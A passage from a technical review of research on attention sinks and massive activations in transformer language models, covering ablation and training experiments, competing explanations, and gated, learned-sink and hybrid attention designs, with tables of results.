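An equal share would be about 0.034, so swapping the processed position signals removes the sink completely. The result for blanking out the word shows that position alone is enough to produce a sink. This also explains why GPT-2 XL had sinks in strings of one repeated token, where the Llama models had none. A learned position vector still marks the first token when all the words are the same. The first token still gets 7 times an equal share without the query bias and 11 times without the three key coordinates, so the paper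 goes too far in describing every part of the circuit as necessary.

The result for the key weights also seems to conflict with Li's, since overwriting the largest coordinates in the residual stream did not affect GPT-2's sink. Normalisation may explain the difference, though neither study tested this. When the massive activations are removed from the vector, normalisation enlarges the remaining coordinates, which may be enough to support the sink. Zeroing the key weights doesn't change the normalised vector, so the other coordinates are not enlarged.

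Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism produces all sinks. Many models have no query bias and others have no learned position vectors, yet they still form sinks. A method that removes the sink in GPT-2 may therefore have no effect in Llama.

### Sinks without massive activations, and the reverse

Editing a trained model shows what that model relies on, but a model trained under other conditions might learn not to need it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. The standard design, pre-normalisation, rescales a block's input but does not limit the size of its output.

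| Change in training | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Also normalise each block's output | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
| The same, but normalise attention inputs only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42% | 92 |
| Squash each coordinate separately instead of normalising the vector | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |
| Learn only from predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13% | 38,470 |
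| Learn only from predictions at positions 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 6% | 30,634 |

The three changes to normalisation removed most or nearly all of the massive activations but preserved sinks and predictive accuracy. In the model that squashes each coordinate separately, a huge number cannot shrink the rest of the vector, so the model cannot produce a constant key in the usual way. It still made the first token its sink, by a means the researchers did not identify. The last two changes removed most of the sinks but made massive activations eight to ten times larger.

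Small differences in these sink rates mean little, because changing only the learning rate moved the rate between 19% and 52%. The falls to 13% and 6%, and the changes in activation size, are much too large to dismiss as this kind of variation. Massive activations are thus neither necessary nor sufficient for sinks, even though they are part of how standard models form sinks.

That leaves the question of why standard models learn such extreme numbers, when normalisation hides their size from every later block. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the answer in how models learn. During training, an algorithm works backwards from the prediction error and computes a gradient for each number in the model, which indicates how that number should change. These gradients travel back along the attention weights. For the value vector of token *j*,

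$$\nabla v_j = \sum_{i \ge j} \alpha_{ij}\, g_i$$

where *g* is the gradient at the head's output for token *i*. If 2,000 later tokens each give the sink a weight of 0.5, it collects gradients with a total weight of 1,000, while the average token collects a total of 1. In the models that the researchers examined, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times that of other early tokens.

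Normalisation divides by the vector's size in the backward pass as well as the forward pass, so a vector ten times as long passes on roughly a tenth of the gradient. A massive activation could therefore protect earlier layers from the gradients that accumulate at a sink. If so, weakening those gradients by other means should make massive activations unnecessary without removing the sink.

To test this, Chen and colleagues trained models with V-scale, a function that shrinks short value vectors and the gradients passing through them. Sinks tend to have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the typical ratio of the first token's gradient to that of other early tokens fell from about 40 to 5.6. The first token's massive activations became much smaller, but its sink persisted and grew slightly stronger in some layers. A control run that changed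 only the gradients, not the forward computation, had a similar outcome. This control is the best evidence for the explanation, because it rules out the smaller value vectors as the cause. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gated attention, another architectural change, reduces the sink, its gradients and massive activations together in Pythia 410M, so that experiment cannot separate the three.

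V-scale did not make models worse at using information in the prompt. In a test that hides several facts in a long text and asks for one of them, a 1-billion-parameter model with V-scale answered 74% correctly at 1,024 tokens, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. After the context window was extended, the scores at 8,192 tokens were 62% and 48%. Results were mixed on harder tests with a single hidden fact. V-scale also changes the value vectors, so the improvement in retrieval may not come from the smaller massive activations. But a model can evidently find facts in its context without massive activations of the usual size.

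### How massive activations grow during training

Chance largely determines which coordinates hold the massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three training runs of Pythia 410M with different random seeds, and the runs had none of their top three coordinates in common. Within a run, the coordinates settle early. In one run, the top three were in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained the largest to the end.

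McClendon and colleagues trained smaller models and linked the later rise and fall of activations to weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The largest activation grows while the pressure to enlarge it exceeds this shrinkage. Its peak is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak. With no decay, they saw no peak during the experiment. The 7-billion-parameter models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues fit this pattern, with a largest activation of 12,275 without decay and 3,818 with it.

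McClendon and colleagues also refined the gradient explanation. When they removed individual large coordinates from the sink token, the gradient changed in line with the size of the whole vector. Removing the largest coordinate changed that size by only about 5%, so the protection comes from all the large coordinates together.

A sink does not weaken when the model's massive activations shrink late in training. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues doubled the training of their standard model to 200 billion tokens, its largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848, while its sink rate rose from 46% to 63%.

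## Why does training produce sinks?

Models as different as GPT-2 and Llama all end up with sinks, so sinks probably help prediction in all of them. Researchers disagree about how, but most of their explanations start from the softmax function.

### A place for unneeded weight

Suppose an attention head links pronouns to nouns. At a comma, it has no useful information to add, so its best output would be zero, which leaves the residual stream unchanged. But the attention weights have to sum to 1, and softmax gives a token a weight of exactly zero only if its score is infinitely far below another token's. The head can still get close to a zero output by putting nearly all its weight on a token with a very short value vector. Su and colleagues trace this no-operation account to *Quantizable Transformers*, a 2023 paper on compressing models. On this account, scores become extreme because no finite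 gap between them produces an exact zero, so training keeps widening the gap.

A sink does not stop a head from working when there is something to fetch. Take a sink that scores 9.5 and 1,000 ordinary tokens that score 0. Since exp(9.5) is about 13,360 and exp(0) is 1, the sink's weight is

$$\frac{13{,}360}{13{,}360 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.93$$

Now add one token that matches the query and scores 12. Since exp(12) is about 162,755, its weight is

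$$\frac{162{,}755}{162{,}755 + 13{,}360 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.92$$

and the sink drops to less than 8%. The same head can thus rest on the sink and still find a relevant word.

Weaker matches lose a larger share of their weight to the sink. A token that scores 7 would get 52% of the weight without the sink, but gets only 7% with it. The sink's score acts as a threshold for matches, which helps if weak matches are mostly noise and hurts if they are not. The threshold also has to rise as the text gets longer. Among 100,000 tokens that score 0, a sink that scores 9.5 gets only 12% of the weight, and the head's output is mostly an average over all the tokens.

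Gu and colleagues tested the no-operation account by training small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters excluding the word vectors. In some models, they gave each head an extra learned key and fixed its value vector at zero, so the head could put weight there and add nothing. In others, they replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently, so all the weights can be close to zero at once.

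| Attention in the model | Heads with a sink at the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | 41.7 |
| Softmax with an extra zero-value key | 0% | 41.3 |
| Sigmoid | 0.4% | 40.4 |
| Sigmoid, with weights rescaled to sum to 1 | 30.2% | 42.1 |

The last row is the most informative, because it shows that the sigmoid itself does not prevent sinks. They return once the weights have to sum to 1. (For the plain sigmoid, Gu and colleagues rescaled the weights only to measure the sink, not in the model.)

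In the models with the extra key, the sink moved to that key, where 73% of heads now had one. Gu and colleagues then gave the key a fixed value vector and tried increasing lengths for it. At length 5, 44% of heads still had a sink on the key, and at length 20 only 1.5% did, while 26% had one on the first token again. Heads evidently stop using a sink that adds too much to their output. The no-operation account predicts this result, which is hard to explain if sinks are only a side effect of how softmax treats large scores.

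The sigmoid result also held in a model with 1 billion parameters, where 2.5% of heads had a sink, compared with 45% in the softmax model. But the sigmoid model's perplexity, which had been slightly better than softmax's at smaller scale, was now slightly worse, at 22.2 against 21.5. Softpick, a sink-free variant of softmax that can output exact zeros, performs almost as well as softmax in small models, but *Underscoring the Problem* (2026) reports that it falls behind as models grow. Experiments on small models therefore show that sinks depend on normalisation, but they are a poor guide to whether large models can do without normalisation and not perform worse.

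### Active and dormant heads

If a head attends to a sink when it has nothing to contribute, it should do so on some inputs and not on others. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) uses an artificial task with both kinds of input. Each sequence consists of a start marker followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. After any of three trigger characters (*t*, *e* and the space), the next character instead repeats the one before the trigger.

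Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head. The feed-forward block learned the character probabilities, which need no information from other tokens, and the head learned to copy. On trigger characters, the head attended to the previous character. On all others, it attended to the start marker, which had the shortest value vector in the sequence. They call the head active on trigger characters and dormant on the rest.

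Guo and colleagues also explain how training could produce a sink. Once a head puts some weight on the start marker, anything in the marker's value vector disturbs the output, so training shrinks the vector. Attention to the marker then disturbs the output less, so training raises the marker's score further. They looked for these changes in the published training checkpoints of OLMo 7B, an open model. The sink's value vector did shrink, and its scores became nearly identical for all queries. They could not confirm that the gap in scores grew at the rate their theory predicts.

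Some heads in full-sized models behave the same way. In Llama 2 7B, Guo and colleagues found a head in the middle of the network that attends to many different tokens in computer code from GitHub but mostly to the first token in Wikipedia articles. A head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker. Researchers picked these heads because their behaviour is easy to interpret, so the examples show that the mechanism exists but not how many sinks it explains.

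A dormant head does not necessarily need a sink. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) points out that each token could attend to itself instead. The head would then transform each token separately, like a small feed-forward block, without moving information between tokens.

### A task that no softmax model can solve without a sink

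Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that for one kind of task there is no such alternative. The input is a start marker followed by tokens with random content, one of which is a trigger. Three coordinates of each vector indicate whether the token is the start marker, the trigger or an ordinary token. If the trigger is at position *j*, the model should output

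$$y_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{j-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{j} x_k & \text{if } i = j \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At the trigger, the right answer is the average of all tokens so far except the start marker. Everywhere else it is zero.

The theorem concerns a single softmax attention layer. For any small ε and δ, there is an error level η such that every model whose worst error is at most η gives the start marker a weight of at least 1 − ε at all non-trigger positions, with probability at least 1 − δ. So as the error approaches zero, the sink's weight at these positions approaches 1.

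The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an accurate model leaves a fair share of its weight on ordinary tokens at non-trigger positions. Its output there has to be close to zero, so the value matrix must turn many ordinary tokens into vectors close to zero. Take two such tokens, *z* and *z′*, and consider the sequences (start, *z*, trigger) and (start, *z′*, trigger). The right answers at the trigger differ by half of *z* − *z′*. But the value matrix has erased both tokens, leaving only the trigger's value vector. The model can change that vector's length but not its direction, so it cannot produce both answers. The start marker is the only token left out of the average, so it is the only one whose value the model can erase without losing information it needs later.

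The same argument applies to any attention whose weights sum to at least some positive constant and never rise when another token is added to the sequence. A sigmoid with rescaled weights meets both conditions, and Gu and colleagues found sinks with it. Ran-Milo constructs an exact solution with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to 1. This solution gives the start marker no weight. In experiments on sequences of 16 tokens, the softmax model put nearly all its weight on the start marker at every non-trigger position, while the ReLU model put almost none there.

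For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees much less. It shows only that at least one layer must have a sink at one or more non-trigger positions, whereas the models people use have sinks in a large share of their heads. In one of Ran-Milo's four-layer models, a head in the last layer gave the start marker almost no weight. The theorem also covers only models made entirely of attention layers. A real transformer has feed-forward blocks, which might partly remove unwanted outputs, and it can tolerate small ones.

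Súkeník and colleagues object to another assumption. The proof moves a pair of tokens from anywhere in the sequence to positions 2 and 3, which is possible only if the same vectors can occur there. In a language model, a token's vector changes with its position and the preceding text, so this condition often fails. Their own result doesn't need the assumption. It shows that, under conditions they checked in trained language models, a head outputs zero for a token if and only if the token attends to a sink. They can also derive Ran-Milo's main theorem from a more general version of this result. The link between zero output and sinks is therefore fairly secure, but neither proof shows how often a language model benefits from a head that outputs zero.

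### Too much mixing

Heads may use sinks to keep tokens distinct in deep models. Attention averages vectors at every layer, so over dozens of layers the vectors of different tokens become more and more alike unless something counteracts the averaging. This effect is known as oversmoothing. An earlier proof, which Súkeník and colleagues cite, shows that the vectors collapse extremely fast with depth, but it covers only transformers without residual connections, normalisation or feed-forward blocks.

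With residual connections, even a head that attends to all tokens equally can make them less alike. Suppose that every token's vector is the sum of a part that all tokens share and an individual part, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. If the individual parts are also at right angles to one another, the cosine similarity between any two tokens is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Equal attention over a long text averages the individual parts away and returns only the shared part. What happens next depends on the head's value and output matrices:

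| What the head adds to each token | Shared part afterwards | Similarity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (attention on a sink with zero value) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Half of the average vector | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| Minus half of the average vector | 0.5 | 0.20 |

Súkeník and colleagues proved a general version of this and gave conditions under which broader attention raises or lowers the similarity between tokens. They then measured trained heads in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT-2 XL and Mistral 7B. In most of these heads, similarity rose as attention became more even.

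This explains why heads avoid broad attention, but not why they choose the first token. If each token in the example attended to itself, the head would add half of the token's own vector. Both parts would grow to 1.5 and the similarity would stay at 0.5. Súkeník and colleagues find that this diagonal pattern is also common in trained models, though less so than sinks. They attribute the difference to the size of the weights a model needs to produce each pattern. In a wide range of settings, a sink needs smaller weights, and weight decay penalises large ones.

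If the penalty on large weights helps produce sinks, stronger weight decay should produce more of them. In small models trained by Gu and colleagues, 15% of heads had a sink without weight decay, 18% at the usual strength and 41% at five times that strength. At much higher strengths, the models trained badly and the sinks vanished. The rise from 15% to 41% supports the idea, but weight decay can't explain the sinks that formed without it.

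The over-mixing account can also explain what massive activations are for. According to *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the other tokens. If so, a model whose sink had nothing to pass on would not need massive activations. The paper reports that removing the sink's value vector can restore sinks in a model whose massive activations have been completely suppressed. This explanation also fits well with Gu and colleagues' models with the zero-value key, which had sinks on that key but no massive activations.

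*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano et al., 2026) extends the idea to the whole network. It proposes that models mix tokens broadly in the early layers, limit mixing in the middle layers and refine selected tokens in the late ones. This fits the near absence of sinks in the lowest layers of Llama 2 7B. But the proposal only describes where mixing happens, and a model could follow the same schedule for other reasons.

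### Does a sink do nothing?

Under the no-operation account, the sink's value vector is negligible. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token in Llama 3.1 8B received 71% of the attention on average but made up 14% of the contribution to the output. Its contribution was therefore not zero, though it was only a fifth of what would be expected from its attention weight.

They also found that the value vectors of ordinary tokens pointed slightly the same way, with a cosine of about 0.2 between them, while the sink's value vector pointed slightly the other way, with a cosine of about −0.2. They conclude that the sink actively suppresses information by cancelling the small contributions from many irrelevant tokens.

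The softmax example shows how this could work. Suppose that the ordinary value vectors have length 1 and the sink's has length 0.1, with the cosines that Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured. The 1,000 ordinary tokens share 7% of the weight. Because their value vectors have a direction in common, their average has a length of about 0.45, so together they add 0.07 × 0.45 ≈ 0.03 in that direction. The sink adds a vector of length 0.93 × 0.1 = 0.093, of which about 0.04 points the opposite way and nearly cancels the leak from the ordinary tokens.

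Cunningham and Muça Cirone approximate the length of a head's output as

$$\lVert o \rVert \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2 \lVert v_1 \rVert^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}$$

Here α is the sink's weight, *v*₁ is its value vector, κ is the length of the ordinary tokens' average value vector, and γ is the dot product of that average with *v*₁. In the example, the output is shortest when the sink's weight is about 0.88, where its length is 0.080, compared with 0.100 when the sink takes all the weight. They also found that the output is shortest at a sink weight below 1 in Llama 3.1 8B, and take this as evidence against the view that a head's output keeps getting shorter as its sink receives more weight.

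The minimum is weaker evidence of active opposition than it may seem. If the sink's value vector in the example were at right angles to the others (γ = 0), the output would still be shortest at a weight of about 0.95. By the formula, the minimum occurs at a weight of 1 only if the sink's value vector points sufficiently in the same direction as the others. The negative cosine is better evidence because it is a direct measurement.

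When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the sink's value vector to zero, the model's predictions got worse, and the outputs of the quietest heads moved into the narrow range of directions that ordinary value vectors occupy. So without the sink's value, nothing counteracts the leak before it reaches the residual stream.

This refutes the claim that the sink's value vector has no effect in a trained model, but it does not show that the vector matters because it cancels the leak. In the example, most of the sink's vector, about 0.08 of its 0.093, is at right angles to the direction that the ordinary tokens share. If every text opens with the same start marker, this part is a constant that later layers have adapted to during training. Removing it could harm predictions even without a leak to cancel. A better test would remove only the component that opposes the ordinary tokens' shared direction.

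Models can also learn to do without the opposing value vector. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, the extra key's value was exactly zero, so it could not oppose anything, yet perplexity was as good as the ordinary model's. Those models were small, and other parts of the network may have taken over the cancelling. Still, the opposing value vector seems more likely to be something trained models use than the reason they form sinks.

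### Which results separate the explanations

These explanations overlap more than the disputes over them suggest. A head that puts its weight on a sink adds little to the residual stream and mixes few tokens, so one sink can serve both purposes. Active and dormant states describe when a head does this, and the necessity theorem gives a case in which it must. All of the explanations predict that sinks will disappear if weights no longer have to sum to 1, so the sigmoid experiments cannot distinguish between them. The zero-value key cannot either, because it gives a head both a place to put its weight and a way to avoid mixing.

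Guo and colleagues and Ran-Milo both found strong sinks in models with a single layer, where vectors pass through attention only once and so cannot be averaged repeatedly. Oversmoothing across layers is therefore not necessary for sinks, though it may still be part of the reason that deep models have so many.

The head in Llama 2 7B that is inactive on Wikipedia articles and active on code also supports the no-operation account. If a head specialises in code, we would expect it to be inactive on prose. The over-mixing account doesn't explain why the need to keep tokens apart would depend on the subject of the text.

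The over-mixing account implies that a head should need a sink more when it can average over more tokens. Gu and colleagues trained models in which each token could attend only to a window of recent tokens, and sinks emerged only when the window was large enough. A simpler explanation for this result is that most tokens could not attend to the sink when the window was small, because the sink formed on the first token of the whole text rather than the first token of each window.

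When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on predictions from later positions, the sink rate dropped sharply. None of these explanations easily fits that result, because heads should have unneeded attention weight late in a text as well as early, and long contexts should increase the danger of mixing. They conclude that the distribution of context lengths in training drives the formation of sinks, and that sinks bias some heads towards nearby words.

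The sinks may also have moved from the first token. When Gu and colleagues trained a model without predictions for the first five tokens of each text, the sink appeared on any one of the five instead of always on the first. If something similar happened among the first thousand or so tokens in the larger model, a rate that counts only sinks at the first token would miss most of them.

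## Do models without sinks use their context better?

If sinks carried contextual knowledge, a model that never formed them should be worse at finding facts in its prompt. Training such a model is a fairer test than removing the sink from a model that has already been trained. When Rulli and colleagues blocked the sink in Llama 3.1 8B, the model could hardly solve word problems, but it had learned to work with a sink, so this result does not show what the sink contained.

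In a toy example, Ran-Milo's ReLU model formed no sink and was about as accurate as the softmax model on the trigger task, which depends entirely on the input. Most of the evidence from language models involves output gates.

### Output gates

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by a gate before the output matrix:

$$o'_i = o_i \odot \sigma(W_g\, h_i)$$

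Here *h* is the normalised vector of the attending token, *W* is a trained matrix, and σ is the sigmoid function. The gate multiplies each coordinate of the output by a number between 0 and 1. If the sigmoid's input is −4 at every coordinate, only 1.8% of the output gets through.

A gated head doesn't need a sink to keep its output close to zero, because it can put its attention weight anywhere and close the gate. The attention weights still sum to 1, but they no longer determine how much the head adds to the residual stream. A passage can therefore receive a large weight and contribute almost nothing.

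Qiu and colleagues trained models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token, on 400 billion tokens each. They tried several kinds of gate:

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to the first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| One number per coordinate | 0.12 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
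| One number per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Same gate for all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the value vectors instead | 0.22 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Same gate for all tokens | 0.34 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Cannot go below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The last row is good evidence for the no-operation account. A gate that can halve a head's output but not reduce it to zero leaves the sink almost intact. The result for the gate on the value vectors also fits, because that gate can remove the contribution of a token that receives attention but cannot turn off a head for one particular query.

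Gated models predict text better, but not necessarily because they lack sinks. The gate that cannot go below 0.5 left the sink in place and still achieved nearly half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. Without a gate, a head's value and output matrices are equivalent to a single matrix, so adding anything non-linear between them lets the head compute more. Normalising each head's output, without a gate, reduced perplexity to 5.85.

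To test the use of context, Qiu and colleagues took models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and trained them further on texts of 32,000 tokens. They then extended the limit to 128,000 with YaRN, a method that changes the rotation speeds in RoPE. These are the scores on RULER, a set of artificial long-context tasks such as finding facts hidden in filler:

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
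|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 88.9 | 85.9 | 83.2 | 79.5 | | |
| Gate | 90.6 | 87.1 | 84.6 | 79.8 | | |
| No gate, extended | 82.9 | 71.5 | 61.2 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 31.7 |
| Gate, extended | 88.1 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 72.9 | 66.6 | 58.8 |

Before the extension, the gated model was slightly better at every length. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that first-token sinks carry knowledge from the context. The small size of the gain also counts against the common complaint that sinks waste attention. If nearly half of the model's attention had been unavailable for reading, freeing it should have improved the result by more than 0.3 points at 32,000 tokens.

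After the extension, the difference is large. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ordinary models rely on sinks to adjust their attention weights, and that the sinks adapt poorly when RoPE changes, though they acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation. The gate also changes what a head can compute, and that change alone might make the model more robust. One could check this by extending the context of the model whose gate cannot go below 0.5, since it has both the non-linearity and the sink.

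In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park examine what the gate removes. When many tokens attend to the same sink, their head outputs share a component, so the outputs vary together across positions. The researchers compared these shared patterns before and after the gate in a Qwen model with 1 billion parameters, using 16 texts of 512 tokens. They first rescaled every coordinate so that uniform shrinkage would not count. Patterns closely aligned with sinks kept 74% of their strength, while weakly aligned patterns kept 94.5%. When the gate used one average value per token instead of a separate value for each coordinate, the figures were 96% and 99%.

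In absolute size, both kinds of pattern shrank to less than 5% of their original strength, so the gate weakens nearly everything, and the sink's pattern somewhat more. The study counted a token as a sink if it received at least half as much attention as the most-attended token, so some tokens always qualified, however weak the sinks were. It also measured how similar the outputs were, not whether they still held the facts needed to answer a question.

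### Recall by position in a small pilot

A model may retrieve facts well on average and still miss those near the start of a long text. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, tested this on a laptop with models of about one million parameters. They hid a pair of symbols, a key and its value, among filler and three other pairs, and the model had to give the value for a named key. The training texts were 96 tokens long, and the test texts were up to 768 tokens long.

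This is the percentage of correct answers at 768 tokens, by the position of the pair:

| Model | First quarter | Second | Third | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 20.6 | 22.3 | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Gate | 35.7 | 25.7 | 29.8 | 35.9 |

The gated model seems much better at retrieving values from the beginning of the text, but even in its best quarters it scored only about 11 points above chance. Chance is 25%, the score of a model that picks one of the four values in the text at random. The ungated model showed no sign of retrieval in the first half of the text. Rizwan and colleagues describe the gated model as relying more on the end of the text, but their figures show the opposite.

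The advantage also depends on the text length. At 384 tokens, the gated model favored the end of the text more strongly, scoring 10.3 points higher in the last quarter than in the first, compared with 1.0 for the ungated model. Each design had only three training runs. At 96 tokens, the gap between the last and first quarters had a standard deviation of 16.5 points across runs of the ungated model, so a 15-point improvement in one quarter could easily be chance.

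Losing the sink also cannot explain the improvement, because the gated models still had one. At 96 tokens, average attention to the first token fell from 31.6% without gates to 26.1% with them, a relative drop of 17%, while individual ungated runs ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%. At 768 tokens, it fell from 12.6% to 10.3%. The average gate value was 0.69, compared with 0.12 in the large models of Qiu and colleagues, so these gates stayed mostly open. The pilot therefore provides very little evidence about gates that do remove the sink.

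Another comparison in the same study did remove the sink. When Rizwan and colleagues trained the ungated model only on the final answer, instead of on predictions at every position, attention to the first token fell to 4.9% and varied little between runs. Recall was 33.3%, compared with 32.0% for ordinary training. At this size, losing the sink did not make recall worse, though neither model was far above guessing. The researchers plan to run their tests on Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at up to a million tokens.

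### Learned sink terms

Another approach keeps the sink but takes it out of the text. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces it to a 2023 proposal by Evan Miller to add 1 to the denominator of softmax. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models replace the 1 with a number that each head learns:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{e^{b} + \sum_{n \le i}\exp(s_{in})}$$

Here *s* is the usual attention score and *b* is the learned term. *Heads of Security* (2026), a paper on defending models against malicious prompts, explains that *b* takes a share of the weight as if it were another token, and that the model discards this share without rescaling the others. The weights on real tokens can therefore sum to much less than 1. The survey by Su and colleagues lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with this design.

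*Affine-Scaled Attention* objects that the term is the same for every input, which limits how well a head can adjust its output to the context. The limit is only partial, because the term still gets less weight when a token matches the query strongly, as a first-token sink does. But a fixed value that suits short texts may be too low for long ones.

Queipo-de-Llano et al. found that gpt-oss 20B, which has learned sinks, still forms ordinary first-token sinks, particularly in its middle layers. They suggest that the model still needs the first token because a learned sink has no value vector and so cannot add a constant to the output. This seems to conflict with the results of Gu et al., whose small models lost the first-token sink completely when given an extra key with a zero value vector. The larger model may use a constant in ways the small ones did not, but neither study tested this.

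Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, compared several designs in short training runs of models with 340 million parameters. Using Gu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3, they found first-token sinks in 35% of heads with softmax, 16% with Miller's added 1, 9% with a learned sink and 2% with an output gate. Softpick, their own replacement for softmax, had none:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\max(e^{s_{ij}} - 1,\ 0)}{\sum_{n \le i} |e^{s_{in}} - 1|}$$

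A token with a negative score gets no weight but still adds to the denominator, so the weights need not sum to 1.

The short runs were no use for testing retrieval, but Zuhri and colleagues also trained softmax and Softpick models for longer and asked them to find a passkey:

| Text length in tokens | 890 | 1,983 | 3,075 | 4,167 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.5% | 97.0% | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| Softpick | 94.0% | 91.0% | 75.0% | 66.5% |

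A model without sinks can evidently find a fact that appears only in its prompt, but no better than an ordinary model can. At 1.8 billion parameters, Softpick did worse than the ordinary model on every test, including one that involves supplying the last word of a passage (43.5% correct, against 49.4%). It also did worse on general science questions, so its weakness is not specific to using context.

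Zuhri and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. In the larger model, 21% of heads almost always output zero, so part of the model may be idle. Softpick may also give relevant tokens too little weight in long texts. If one token scores 5 and 1,000 irrelevant tokens score −1, the relevant token gets about 19% of the weight and the others get none, so the head passes on the right information at about a fifth of its strength. With 10,000 irrelevant tokens, the share falls to 2.3%. Both explanations concern Softpick's formula and may not apply to other models without sinks.

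### Hybrid models

Hybrid models replace most of their attention layers with linear attention. A linear layer does not store every earlier key and value. It keeps a matrix of fixed size and updates it at each token:

$$S_t = F_t S_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t, \qquad o_t = q_t S_t$$

*F* controls how quickly old content fades. These layers have no softmax and no weights that must sum to 1, so they don't need a sink. The computation for each new token does not grow with the length of the text, but a fixed matrix can store only a limited amount of information, so designers keep some layers of full attention.

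*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that where massive activations appear depends on where the full-attention layers are. In models with one full-attention layer in every twelve, the sink token's largest activation peaked just before that layer in at least 99.4% of cases. In one of the models, layer 11 wrote the activation, the token acted as a sink in layer 12, and layer 12 then cancelled most of the activation. With one full-attention layer in three, the activations stayed high between those layers, much as they do in ordinary transformers. The pattern also appeared in 12 published models with up to 397 billion parameters.

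Adding output gates to the full-attention layers made the massive activations much smaller but did not remove them. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, which have such gates, still show the pattern. A gated or hybrid model can therefore still have massive activations. It is not known whether hybrids use their context better because they have fewer sinks. The two hybrids in Rizwan and colleagues' pilot scored below chance, probably because the researchers had left out a correction that lets linear layers overwrite old content.

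### What current open models use

Sebastian Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, catalogues the designs of open models. Gated attention is common among those of October and November 2026, with and without linear layers:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent Hy4 770B | 20 November | Gated attention in all 78 layers |
| Marin's 535B base model | 17 November | Gated attention in all 48 layers |
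| Nous Research's version of Qwen3.8 27B | 6 November | 16 layers of gated attention, 48 linear layers |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | 24 layers of gated attention, 69 linear layers |
| Mistral's 1-trillion-parameter model | 29 October | No gates, learned sinks or linear layers listed |
| Recursive's 40B coding model | 18 October | Learned sinks |

The catalogue probably understates the number of learned sinks. Its entry for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 mentions none, although that model extends MiMo-V2-Flash, which has them.

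Recursive's model limits most of its layers to a window of recent tokens. Raschka's companion list, *attention mechanism distribution*, shows that gpt-oss and MiMo-V2-Flash also mix windowed and full attention. This may be why their developers chose learned sinks, which are always available, even when the first token is outside the window.

### Changing the sinks of a finished model

Some sinks after the first token seem to be dispensable, even in a model that has learned to use them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks*, looked for tokens that received more than five times the average attention in Llama 2 7B Chat. Start markers made up 48% of them, full stops 29% and line breaks 19%. The researchers left the first token alone, reduced the attention to the later sinks, and shared the difference among the other tokens in proportion to their existing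 weights.

They did this to one head at a time and measured accuracy on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Accuracy rose in about 77% of cases and fell by at most 0.39%. They then used a small sample of questions to choose which heads to adjust, and tested the result on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. Without worked examples in the prompt, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 63.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, from 65.8% to 68.4% for the 13B version and from 61.9% to 69.2% for Llama 30B. With five worked examples, average accuracy for the 13B version rose by only 0.3 points.

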